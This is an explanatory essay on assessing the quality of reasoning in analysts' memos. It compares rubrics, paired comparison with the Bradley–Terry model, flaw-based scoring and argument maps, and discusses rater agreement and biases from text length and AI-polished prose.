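The standard on visual information caused the most disagreement. Without it, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as large a gain as doubling the number of raters gives. The standard calls for visuals "where appropriate", and raters may have disagreed about how to score a report that had no charts and perhaps needed none. A rubric for reasoning loses little by omitting this standard, since charts have little to do with the quality of an argument.

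The gain might be smaller with new reports, because Marcoci and colleagues identified the weak criterion and measured the improvement from the same ratings. Using agreement to decide which criteria to drop is also risky, because a rubric that kept only what raters could easily agree on might measure just surface features such as headings and footnotes. Accuracy ratings were only weakly related to ratings on the other standards, and the rubric's internal consistency improved when the researchers removed both accuracy and visuals. But van Gelder considers accurate judgment central to good intelligence.

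### Whether training helps

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes two earlier, smaller experiments with the same scale. In the first, 41 postgraduates in London had half an hour to read the scale and ask general questions about it. Three of them then scored each of 27 reports. In the second, 36 other postgraduates also spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in groups of two or three and agreeing on the result. They then individually scored 13 of the original reports.

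| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports scored | 27 | 13 |
| ICC, average of three raters | 0.294 | 0.612 (10 reports) |
| 95% interval for the ICC | −0.33 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.89 |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.293 | 0.614 |

Both figures roughly doubled, and Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman conclude that the practice substantially improved agreement. But the intervals are so wide that either ICC could be close to zero, and with so few reports, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

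The researchers had also chosen the 13 reports because they produced the least agreement in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably chance and would tend not to recur, so agreement should have risen somewhat even without practice. People who had practised together also went on to score the same report. If one group's practice discussions had made its members generous, they would all give their report a high score, and the ICC would count this as a difference in quality between reports.

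Training raters is still a sensible precaution. Research on rubrics in universities has often found that it improves agreement, and a 45-minute session doesn't take long. But Marcoci and colleagues' fifteen raters had two hours of training, and a single rater's scores were still unreliable. That study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much worse the scores would have been without training.

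The comparison with experts is the closest these studies come to testing validity. The experts were members of the SWARM team, who knew the problems well and had rated the reports from 0 to 100 without using the rubric. Their ratings agreed quite closely, with an ICC of 0.79 for three of them. However, the team had also written and discussed the reports, so its members may have had similar opinions about what a good answer looked like. Agreement between rubric scores and their ratings is some evidence that the rubric captures what experienced people regard as good reasoning. Neither study tested whether high-scoring reports reach true conclusions more often.

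Agreement also depended on how the researchers combined the ratings. Besides adding up the points, they tried a rule that gave each report an overall level from 0 to 4. The top level required an excellent rating on five of the standards and at least a good one on the other three. In the first experiment, the ICC under this rule was about zero. A rule like this prevents good charts from making up for bad logic, but a disagreement over one standard can move a report to a different level.

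### From the memo to the analyst

The ICC figures so far describe how reliably raters score a report. If the ministry wants to know how well an analyst reasons, it also has to consider that she may do well on grain and badly on steel, or have a bad day. *Generalizability theory* extends the ICC by estimating each of these sources of error separately. If every analyst writes $n_t$ memos on the same topics, and the same $n_r$ raters score them all, the reliability of an analyst's average score is

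$$\frac{V_p}{V_p + \dfrac{V_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_{pr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{V_e}{n_t n_r}}$$

Here $V_p$ is the variation between analysts in general ability, $V_{pt}$ comes from analysts doing better on some topics than others, $V_{pr}$ comes from raters differing in which analysts' work they prefer, and $V_e$ is everything else. If analysts write on several days, researchers can add a similar term for occasions.

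Suppose these four shares are 30%, 30%, 10% and 30%. One memo with one rater gives a reliability of 0.30. Fifteen raters for that memo raise it only to 0.48, because they all judge the analyst on the same topic. Five memos with three raters each also take fifteen ratings per analyst, but give a reliability of 0.73. The shares here are invented, and a ministry would need to run its own trial to estimate the real ones. But when performance varies a lot between topics, extra raters can't make up for having only one memo.

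Rubrics in higher education are often used to assess students rather than texts. The Association of American Colleges and Universities publishes a set called VALUE, one of which covers critical thinking. It has five criteria: how well the student explains the issue, uses evidence, examines context and assumptions, takes a position, and draws conclusions. Raters score the work on each criterion from 1 ("benchmark") to 4 ("capstone"), or 0 if it falls below the lowest level.

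The VALUE rubric overlaps with Directive 203 on evidence, assumptions and logic, but has no standards for charts or for expressing probabilities. It is also far shorter and must fit assignments in any subject, which leaves more to the rater's judgment. Longer guidance might help, though two pages per standard did not produce good agreement between single raters in Melbourne. The association intends the rubric for evaluating programmes of study, not for grading individual students. Rater noise is less of a problem for that use because it largely averages out over hundreds of essays.

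The rubric's levels describe students' progress over a degree, which essays written with a chatbot may not show. The intelligence scale avoids this problem as long as agencies use it only to judge reports.

### Scoring by finding flaws

Van Gelder thinks that checking a report against every standard may take as much work as writing it. To judge whether an analyst has considered the right alternatives, a rater first has to work out what they are. Van Gelder therefore proposes, based on an idea by his colleague Ashley Barnett, that a report start with full marks and lose some for each reasoning flaw the rater identifies, depending on how serious the flaw is. A single fatal flaw makes the overall rating poor.

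In the grain memo, a rater might notice that the analyst looked only at years in which the neighbour restricted exports. The harvest had been bad in each of those years, but the analyst never checked how often bad harvests passed without restrictions. The rater would mark the passage, name the flaw and say how much it weakens the conclusion. The analyst would then know what to fix, which she couldn't learn from a score of 2 for logic.

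Van Gelder also expects this method to be faster, and less affected by how well the reasoning is written or whether the rater already knows the right answer. It has since become the Reasoning Stress Test, in which reviewers identify the structure of an argument, look for flaws, judge their impact and suggest repairs. *Analytic Leadership*, a page by van Gelder's Hunt Lab, says that Australian intelligence managers take a course in it several times a year.

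Evidence that the new method works better is still missing. In *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence organisations*, the Melbourne group announced a randomised comparison in which people would learn one of the two methods and then try to tell well-reasoned reports from poorly reasoned ones, but it does not appear to have published the results. The group acknowledges that raters using the new method give no credit for other virtues of the reasoning.

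The method might also make one of the raters' complaints worse, because an analyst who attempts a fuller explanation gives the rater more to criticise than one who writes a short, cautious memo. Raters who don't know the subject would still find it hard to spot omissions, such as the neighbour's election in the grain memo. And raters could disagree about how serious a flaw is, just as they disagree about whether a report is fair or good.

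### Errors that raters share

Averaging, training and simpler rubrics all reduce disagreement, but raters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose every rater gives two extra points to memos with tidy headings, and only the analysts with a chatbot use such headings. If the reasoning is equally good in both groups, the chatbot group will still score two points higher on average. Adding raters won't reduce this gap, but it will make the estimate more precise, so the false result will look more certain.

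The ICC can't detect a bias that all the raters share, and may even rise because of it. Headings differ from memo to memo and all the raters reward them, so the formula includes their effect in $V_{\text{work}}$. Practice sessions could also raise the ICC in this way if raters settle on a shared rule that happens to favour tidy layout. An AI rater would make extra ratings easy to get, but copies of the same model are likely to share preferences.

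Random noise makes a real effect look smaller (attenuation), but a large enough study can still find it. Shared bias can make an effect appear where none exists or hide a real one, and a larger study won't correct this.

Researchers can reduce the problem by not telling raters who used AI and by giving all memos the same layout before scoring. Neither step removes a fluent style, so they should also test the raters. They could have an editor improve the prose of half of a set of memos without changing the arguments, then insert a serious reasoning error into some of the edited memos and some of the unedited ones. If the raters reward the editing more than they penalise the errors, their scores are poor evidence about reasoning, even if they agree closely.

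## Choosing the better-reasoned of two texts

A manager who can't decide whether a grain memo deserves a 4 or a 5 may still know which of two memos is better reasoned. In *paired comparison*, raters only choose the better of two texts, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. Education researchers call this comparative judgement, and researchers who study reasoning often call it forced choice.

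### Why comparing can be easier

Raters who choose between two texts don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. A strict manager and a generous one will give the same two memos different scores, but they may well agree on which is better reasoned.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 people each. Some participants estimated quantities, such as the distance between two cities, and others only chose the larger of two. When the researchers converted the estimates into choices, those for city distances were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 17% for direct choices. Direct choices did better in all seven tasks, but the gap was small (29% disagreement against 31%) when people judged advertising taglines, the task most like judging a memo.

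A single choice also gives less information than a mark out of 100. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing texts works better than marking them only when people's choices are sufficiently less noisy than their marks.

### From choices to a scale

Suppose 15 raters compare each pair of three grain memos, A, B and C. A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. The simplest score is the *winning percentage*, which is 73% for A, 50% for B and 27% for C.

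Winning percentages are fair only if raters compare each memo with similar opponents. If raters compare a fourth memo, D, only with C, and D wins 10 to 5, its winning percentage is 67%. That puts D well ahead of B, although B did just as well against C.

The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this. It gives each text a score $\theta$ and assumes that the chance of text $i$ beating text $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

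$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.69 gives the higher-scoring text a two-in-three chance, and a gap of 1.39 gives it an 80% chance. Software looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. In this example, the scores are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and D, and −0.69 for C.

Raters don't need to compare every pair. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten comparisons for every text are generally enough. For 100 memos, that is about 1,000 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

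### Testing the choices against right answers

Some advocates of comparative judgement argue that experts' collective choices are valid by definition, because quality is whatever experts recognise as good. Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, reject this argument. They object, among other things, that researchers sometimes remove experts whose choices don't fit the rest, which makes little sense if expert judgement defines quality. In a reply on a Loughborough University blog, researchers who use the method largely agree that this "intrinsic validity" is a weak basis for major reforms.

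*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on problems with known answers. In early 2019, as part of the CREATE programme, 18 teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve problems that included law-school logic questions, probability puzzles and working out where a photograph was taken. They wrote 279 rationales, averaging 162 words, for 17 problems.

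The raters were 218 novices recruited online and six experts who had taught logic. They read a problem and two teams' rationales, then chose the team that had justified its answer better. Three novices judged each pair, and for nine of the problems two experts also judged each pair. Nobody told the raters which answers were right.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the rationale with the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
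| Agreed with another rater | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Median time per choice | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

The first row leaves out pairs with equally accurate answers. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives 68% and 78% because it counted the majority's choice for each pair. The table slightly overstates the experts' lead because they judged fewer problems. On the nine problems that both groups judged, the experts were right 76% of the time and the novices 66%.

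The third row uses the kappa formula, with chance agreement taken as 50%. Marcoci and colleagues write that rating scales suffer from variability between raters and that forced choice "eliminates these problems". But two novices disagreed on almost three pairs in ten, and no group in the study scored the same texts with a rubric. Agreement can be higher with other texts. Judges comparing 12-year-olds' writing agreed 87% of the time, or 0.74 after correcting for chance, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*.

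We shouldn't expect raters to choose the more accurate side every time, because a well-reasoned text can reach a wrong answer. But the rationales included the teams' answers, so a rater who could solve the problem might have picked the team that got it right without weighing its argument. The experts' training in logic would have helped them solve it. A manager reading two memos about next winter's grain exports can't work out the right answer this way, so choices might be less accurate there.

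The raters also agreed with each other more than their accuracy would predict. Two people who each pick the more accurate side 62.2% of the time, and have nothing else in common, would agree on only 53% of pairs, and two experts would agree on 62%. Some of the extra agreement must come from easy pairs, which nearly everyone judges alike. But the raters probably also shared preferences that had little to do with the answer, perhaps for careful reasoning, which the method should measure, or for longer texts.

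### Where raters chose the wrong side

The averages hide large differences between problems, as this selection shows:

| Problem | Answers that were right | Novices chose the more accurate side | Experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning 1 | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Identifying the source of a text | 17% | 74% | – |
| Estimating the sweets in a jar | 23% | 51% | – |
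| Probability (Bayesian) puzzle | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Critical reasoning 2 | 86% | 36% | – |

The 36% is worse than chance, but it is based on only 13 texts, of which about two could have been wrong. Every comparison that counted included one of those two, so the result may only mean that one or both were unusually persuasive. The 98% at the top of the table is no more reliable, because only one of the 16 texts on that problem was wrong.

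The probability puzzle is more worrying. A game-show contestant has to guess whether a mystery person belongs to Group A or Group B, each with 100 members. In Group A, 20% of members have a flying licence, compared with 60% in Group B, and the mystery person doesn't have one. That leaves 80 people without a licence in A and 40 in B, so the chance that the person is from A is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

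One of the published rationales counts people in this way. Another defines its symbols, applies Bayes' theorem and arrives at 25%, because it calculates the chance for someone who *does* have a licence. The second text is longer and looks more technical, so a rater who spends 15 seconds choosing could easily think it is more rigorous.

Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the experts did badly because so few of the answers were accurate. Most comparisons on this puzzle were between two wrong answers, and the researchers counted the one closer to the correct answer as more accurate. A lucky guess can be closer than an answer reached by a sound method with one slip, so some of the experts' apparent mistakes may have been good judgments of reasoning.

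Right answers were also scarce when teams had to identify the source of a text, but novices chose well in that task, perhaps because a correct source is easy to recognise once someone has found it. If so, the method should work worst on forecasts and other questions where a right answer doesn't stand out.

### How much of the judgment is length

Marcoci and colleagues correlated each text's winning percentage with the accuracy of its answer, using 148 texts on the nine shared problems. The correlation was 0.41 when experts chose between the texts and 0.34 when novices did. The correlation between word count and accuracy was 0.27.

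The experts were therefore doing more than picking the longer text, because choices based only on length would predict accuracy about as well as length does. This is less clear for the novices, because with 148 texts, the difference between 0.34 and 0.27 could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a model to predict winning percentages from 121 features of the text, such as its use of pronouns or emotional words. Their method drops features that add little to the prediction. It dropped word count and kept a measure of comparative language, which rises with words like "previous", "average" and "more than". The two measures had a correlation of 0.72, and when features overlap that much, the model can drop one even if raters respond to both. Raters may therefore still have responded to length.

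The model predicted accuracy better than word count did on new texts about problems in its training data, but it struggled to do as well as word count on other problems. A ministry that trained such a model on memos about grain therefore could not trust its scores for memos about steel.

It takes words to set out evidence and answer objections, so a link between length and quality isn't always a bias. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) separated length from quality by padding ten reviews of machine-learning papers from an average of 268 words to 755, mostly by repeating what was already there. Then 458 researchers each rated either an original or a padded review. The padding raised scores by 0.56 points on a 7-point scale. If we pair each rating of a padded review with a rating of its original, the padded one comes out ahead about 64% of the time, counting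 ties as half. The researchers might have noticed the repetition if they had seen both versions side by side.

Not all raters reward length. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, asked 84 trainee teachers to mark English essays by German and Swiss students. Among essays that professional raters had scored 2 out of 5, the trainees gave the short ones an average of 2.3 and the long ones 1.5. However, the professionals may have overrated the long essays, in which case the long ones really were worse.

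The ministry can check its raters with pairs in which both memos reach the same answer. If raters nearly always choose the longer memo, length is probably influencing them. Researchers can also limit this influence when they select the pairs. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo and colleagues (2019) chose pairs so that the decision would depend on more than length. Both arguments in a pair also took the same side, so that raters' own opinions mattered less.

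### Sorting with fewer comparisons

If raters prefer memo A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C, so they don't need to compare those two directly. Marcoci and colleagues used this idea to rank texts with a *sorting tree* (an AVL tree, in computer science). Raters first compare a new memo with one from the middle of the current ranking. If they prefer the new memo, they next compare it with one from the middle of the upper half, and if not, with one from the middle of the lower half. This continues until the memo has a place in the ranking. The algorithm then rearranges the tree so that comparisons for the next memo also start near the middle.

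Each comparison halves the remaining possibilities, so ranking $n$ memos takes roughly $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, instead of the $n(n-1)/2$ needed to compare every pair. For 1,000 memos, that is about 10,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. With three raters per comparison, the total is still only about 30,000 ratings.

The extra raters are necessary because a wrong choice early on puts a memo in the wrong half, and later comparisons can't correct this. When three novices decided each comparison by majority, the tree's ranking correlated with the ranking from all the novices' choices at 0.91 on average. With one novice, the average fell to 0.58. For experts, the averages were 0.94 with two raters and 0.47 with one. Each pair of rankings came from the same ratings, so even the high correlations don't show that new raters would produce the same order.

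The shortcut also assumes that preferences aren't circular, as they are when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Marcoci and colleagues report that 90% of the experts' triples were consistent, but only 74% of the novices'. Random choices would avoid a circle 75% of the time, so if the researchers counted every triple without a circle as consistent, the novices did no better than chance.

Choosing pairs based on earlier results can also make a scale look more reliable than it is. Among the studies Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed, those that chose pairs this way had an average reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for other studies with a similar range of comparisons per text. Earlier research had shown that this method inflates reliability estimates. For a modest number of memos, random pairs and the Bradley–Terry model are safer.

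### What a choice leaves out

Comparisons rank memos but don't show whether any of them is good enough to send to the minister, since the best of ten bad memos still comes first. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding a point to every score changes none of the predictions, and software usually sets the average score to about zero. If a chatbot improved every analyst's reasoning equally, separate rankings from before and after would therefore look the same. Raters would have to compare old memos with new ones to detect the change. To set a pass mark, the ministry could include in the comparisons a few memos that it has already judged barely acceptable.

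Comparing texts only within a topic causes a similar problem. If raters compare grain memos only with grain memos and steel memos only with steel memos, the model cannot estimate the gap between the two groups. The raters in the study by Marcoci and colleagues always compared answers to the same problem, so a text that won 70% of its comparisons on an easy problem may be no better than one that won 40% on a hard one. Asking raters to compare across topics would put all the texts on one scale, but raters might then favor the text on the topic they know better.

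A choice also shows the analyst only that her memo lost, not whether the sources were weak or the conclusion went too far. Raters can choose separately for each quality, as they did for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality in the collection of 1,271 arguments used by *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026). This shows roughly where a text is weak, but it takes three times as many choices and still doesn't identify the faulty step.

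### When an AI has polished one of the texts

All the texts in the study by Marcoci and colleagues were written in 2019, without help from chatbots. The longer texts tended to have more accurate answers, perhaps because more thought had gone into them. That correlation may no longer hold, because a chatbot can now make a text longer without the writer thinking more. Kusumegi and colleagues found that a similar correlation, between complex writing and research quality, reversed in AI-assisted papers.

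Newer studies suggest that readers like AI-polished prose. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had an AI improve passages from research papers and showed 20 experts both versions. The experts found the AI versions clearer and more exciting, but disagreed on which were more trustworthy.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three abstracts of the same paper, the original, an AI-edited version, and one that an AI wrote from the full paper. Readers preferred the edited version 45% of the time and the other two 27% and 28% of the time. They could not reliably tell which abstracts an AI had worked on.

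In the Bradley–Terry model, we can treat polish as a bonus $b$ that a text receives on top of its score for reasoning:

$$P(\text{polished } i \text{ beats unpolished } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + b)}}$$

The preferences for the edited and original abstracts imply a $b$ of about 0.5, so a polished text would beat an equally good unpolished one 62% of the time. The novices in 2019 also chose the more accurate answer 62% of the time. If both figures held for the ministry's raters, polishing a memo would help it about as much as getting the answer right. This is a rough guide, because abstracts aren't arguments and the AI was a small, older model. Some of the preference may also be deserved, because clearer wording can make the reasoning easier to follow.

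Comparing two memos cancels out a rater's strictness, but not a preference for polish that all the raters share. The ministry could estimate $b$ by occasionally pairing a memo with a polished copy of itself. If raters chose the copy 70% of the time, $b$ would be 0.85. Subtracting 0.85 from the score of every AI-assisted memo would be too crude, because polishing helps analysts who write badly more than those who write well.

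Another option is to have the same AI polish both memos before anyone compares them. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models changed the claims in essays when asked only to correct the grammar. In a separate experiment, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher when people relied heavily on AI. A memo that commits to less is easier to defend, so it could win a comparison. Someone would have to check that each polished memo still makes the analyst's own argument.

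## Argument maps as a scoring method

An *argument map* is a diagram that puts each claim in its own box and uses lines to show which claims support or oppose others. It leaves out most of a text's wording, so polished prose is less likely to sway a rater who scores a map than one who scores a memo. The author must also specify which claim each piece of evidence supports, which is easy to leave vague in a memo.

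Some teachers have students draw argument maps as practice, then use an ordinary test to check whether their reasoning has improved. Other people score the map itself. These uses need separate evidence, because mapping practice could improve reasoning even if map scores didn't measure it.

### The parts of a map

An argument map has the main claim, or conclusion, at the top, with the reasons for it and the objections to it underneath. A reason can contain several claims. In an example from *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004), "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only when combined with "All humans are mortal". The two supporting claims are *co-premises* and count as one reason. If either is false, the reason gives no support. A separate reason has its own line to the conclusion and can still stand if another fails.

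People rarely state premises such as "all humans are mortal", so whoever draws the map has to supply them. Twardy puts these premises in square brackets. His students used two rules to find them. The *Rabbit Rule* is that every important term in the conclusion must also appear in each reason, because nobody can draw a conclusion about rabbits from a reason that doesn't mention rabbits. The *Holding Hands* rule is that every important term in a premise must appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion.

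These rules catch many gaps, but they only check words, so a faulty argument can obey both. An example is "A crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a thick steak, so a crust of bread is better than a thick steak."

Suppose one paragraph of the grain memo reads:

> The neighbour will probably restrict grain exports this winter. Bread prices there have risen by a fifth since spring. The government faces an election in March. A trade agreement forbids export restrictions, but the government broke it two years ago.

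One way to map it, which we can call Map A, is this:

```
The neighbour will probably restrict grain exports this winter.
├─ BECAUSE
│    Bread prices there have risen by a fifth since spring.
│    The government faces an election in March.
│    [Governments facing an election usually restrict grain
│     exports when bread has become expensive.]
└─ HOWEVER
     A trade agreement forbids export restrictions.
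     [The government will keep to the agreement.]
     └─ HOWEVER
          The government broke the agreement two years ago.
```

The four sentences contain five claims, and the map adds two unstated premises. The last claim is an objection to an objection. It weakens the assumption that the government will keep to the agreement, but doesn't directly support the conclusion.

### Scoring the map, and a rival map

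A simple rubric could give the analyst one point for each of the five stated claims she finds, one for each of the four lower claims she attaches correctly, and one for each of the two missing premises she finds. She could get up to two more for judging how strongly the reasons support the conclusion. Map A would earn all 13 points from a rater who reads the paragraph the same way.

Another analyst might treat bread prices and the election as separate reasons. This is Map B:

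```
The neighbour will probably restrict grain exports this winter.
├─ BECAUSE
│    Bread prices there have risen by a fifth since spring.
│    [Governments usually restrict grain exports when bread
│     has become expensive.]
├─ BECAUSE
│    The government faces an election in March.
│    [Governments facing an election usually restrict grain
│     exports to please voters.]
└─ HOWEVER
     (as in Map A)
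```

Nothing in the paragraph settles which map is right. But a rater who would have drawn Map A might score them like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claims found | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Links correct | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Missing premises supplied | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strength judged | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 9 |

Map B loses two points for its links, and then more because the links affect everything else. Separate reasons need different missing premises, and they make the argument look stronger. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent. In Map A, all three premises of the supporting reason have to be true, and the chance of that is $0.8^3$, or 51%. In Map B, each reason has two premises and holds with a chance of 64%, so the chance that at least one holds is

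$$1 - (1 - 0.64)^2 \approx 87\%$$

Twardy found that students' most common error was mistaking co-premises for separate reasons. In the Socrates example this is clearly an error, but in an ordinary memo the rater may be unable to tell an error from another fair reading. Twardy's students disagreed even about the conclusion of a very short letter to a newspaper. Its writer mocked the idea that Shakespeare was Italian because he set plays in Italy, and asked whether Isaac Asimov was a Martian because he set novels in space.

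### Mapping as training

Much of the early evidence that mapping practice improves reasoning comes from the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder developed a course built around mapping software. Twardy, a sceptic from Monash University, took over the lectures, partly to find out whether the course worked only because of van Gelder's enthusiasm. His class of about 135 first-year students gained 0.72 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test over the semester, compared with about 0.8 in van Gelder's earlier classes.

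A new and inexperienced lecturer could therefore get nearly the same result, although van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups. The course had no comparison group, so the 0.72 includes any improvement the students would have made without it.

Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, a master's thesis that van Gelder supervised, provides a rough baseline. It pooled 119 results from 52 studies that tested students before and after a course, and converted them to gains per semester:

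| Type of study | Results | Average gain (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| University courses without philosophy or critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Courses outside philosophy with some critical thinking lessons | 27 | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Critical thinking courses outside philosophy | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Philosophy without critical thinking lessons | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
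| Critical thinking taught by philosophers, no mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| The same with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| The same with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The seven results in the last row must also be among the ten above them, because otherwise the numbers of results would not add up to 119. The other three come from courses that used mapping with less practice, and they would average about 0.45 if all ten results had equal weight. This estimate is rough because larger studies counted for more, but it is much closer to the 0.34 for philosophers' courses without maps than to 0.78.

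A later analysis, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (Van Gelder, 2015), gives similar figures. It pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, and found an average gain of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, with a lot of homework and skilled teachers. After subtracting the normal gain from a semester at university, Van Gelder attributes a gain of about 0.6 overall to the courses.

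*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study with its own comparison group. In a 12-week seminar at Princeton, first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The 105 seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on logical reasoning sections of the LSAT, and the 56 students in the comparison group improved by 0.5.

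Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71, but they appear to have divided the difference by the spread of students' gains. Dividing by the spread of their scores instead gives about 0.5, which is more comparable with the other figures. The seminar students also started with lower scores, which can exaggerate a gain. After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.5 questions, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which is still a large gain for one semester.

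A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also rated essays on the same readings. The 15 seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 essays from a lecture course, though with so few essays the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

### Whether the maps cause the gains

Students who sign up for a demanding course on arguments may be unusually keen to improve. Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign places at random, so to partly address this they looked for comparison students who had wanted a place but not got one. However, the comparison students volunteered or received $20, and may have had less reason to try hard on a second test than students who had just spent a semester on the subject.

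The choice of test matters more. Most earlier studies used the California test, whose two versions share some identical or barely altered questions. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which students took both the California test and the LSAT, and gained only a third as much on the LSAT. If the same were true of the courses with the most practice, their gain of 0.78 would shrink to about 0.26. Twardy argues that the California test isn't close to the training, because its questions look nothing like mapping exercises. That makes teaching to the test unlikely, but students could still have remembered questions.

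The hardest problem is that the Princeton seminar students had extra practice. The seminar was meant to give them at least ten hours a week of analysing arguments, with detailed individual feedback. The comparison students had no such training, so in Trattner's terms this is a comparison with no practice at all. Students who spent the same hours analysing arguments in prose might have improved just as much.

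Van Gelder had already made practice central in a 2006 blog post about attempts to repeat the Melbourne results. He wrote that the method is a lot of practice *using* mapping software, and that the attempts with weak results had usually kept the maps but dropped most of the practice. This is a fair reply, since a study that leaves out much of a treatment can't show that the treatment fails. But it also implies that maps do little by themselves. And unless someone specifies beforehand how many hours are enough, an advocate can explain away any weak result by saying that the students needed more practice.

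Van Gelder believes maps make each hour of practice more useful. A good test would give two groups the same hours, exercises and feedback, with maps for one group and prose for the other. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had run a large randomised trial of this kind. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education and found that 34 had compared groups without random assignment or used similar designs. Twenty-six of the studies had fewer than 50 participants.

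A ministry could still reasonably choose such a course for its analysts, since the course includes both the practice and the maps. There is fairly good evidence that the combination works, but how much the maps contribute is unknown.

### How far raters agree

Someone has to draw a memo's argument map before it can be used for scoring, and people agree more about what the parts of an argument are than about how they connect. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), three people marked up 120 school essays. On a statistic that corrects for chance much as kappa does, their agreement was 0.81 on which passages were parts of an argument and 0.58 on which parts supported or attacked which. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) reports a similar figure, 0.77, for identifying the parts.

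In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether one statement supported another. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.49, because they left 92% of the possible pairs unlinked.

The best evidence on grading finished maps comes from maps made by law students in Pittsburgh, who used a program called LARGO to map arguments that lawyers had made before the US Supreme Court. Their maps showed the legal rules the lawyers proposed, the hypothetical cases the judges used to test those rules, and the facts. Two senior law teachers helped develop the grading criteria and then graded the maps separately. They considered how much of the argument each map covered, how correctly it represented the argument, and how well the student understood it.

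*Assessing Argument Diagrams in an Ill-defined Domain*, by Pinkwart, Lynch and colleagues, reports a weighted kappa of 0.74 between two teachers who graded 57 maps of one case. One teacher graded more harshly, so the researchers first raised those grades to match the other teacher's average. The kappa therefore measures consistency rather than agreement on the original grades. On maps that at least one teacher had placed in the middle of the scale, kappa was only 0.10. Some of that drop comes from the narrower range of quality, but most of a ministry's analysts would probably fall in the middle too.

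In *Computational Argument as a Diagnostic Tool*, Lynch, Ashley and colleagues added 71 maps for each of two other cases. The teachers' rankings correlated at 0.70 to 0.73 in all three cases. The two teachers could still score the same map very differently, and one map received 1 out of 12 from one teacher and 9 from the other.

These figures look better than the single-rater reliability of 0.37 that Marcoci and colleagues found for intelligence reports, but the law students all mapped the same transcript, and each teacher had already mapped it and could refer to those maps. If two analysts mapped their own arguments about grain exports, graders would have no shared transcript to check the maps against. The law students' maps also mainly show how well they understood other people's reasoning.

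### Judging each claim

A rubric can also reward a map just for having the right parts. *Beyond Structure* (2023) criticises this kind of scoring, in which a student gets credit for including a claim, some evidence and a rebuttal, even if the evidence is poor. It proposes the *Rational Force Model*, based on the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss's work, which scores the parts of an argument on their acceptability and relevance. In the grain memo, a rater would ask whether bread prices really have risen by a fifth, and separately whether such a rise would make restrictions more likely.

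In a follow-up, *Argument chains as a tool to improve automated scoring of argumentative writing* (2026), Flammia, Oyler and colleagues applied these criteria to 471 essays by American fifth-graders. They reconstructed each student's chain of reasoning, added the unstated assumptions, and scored every claim for acceptability and relevance. Human raters agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. Most of the remaining discrepancies involved the unstated assumptions.

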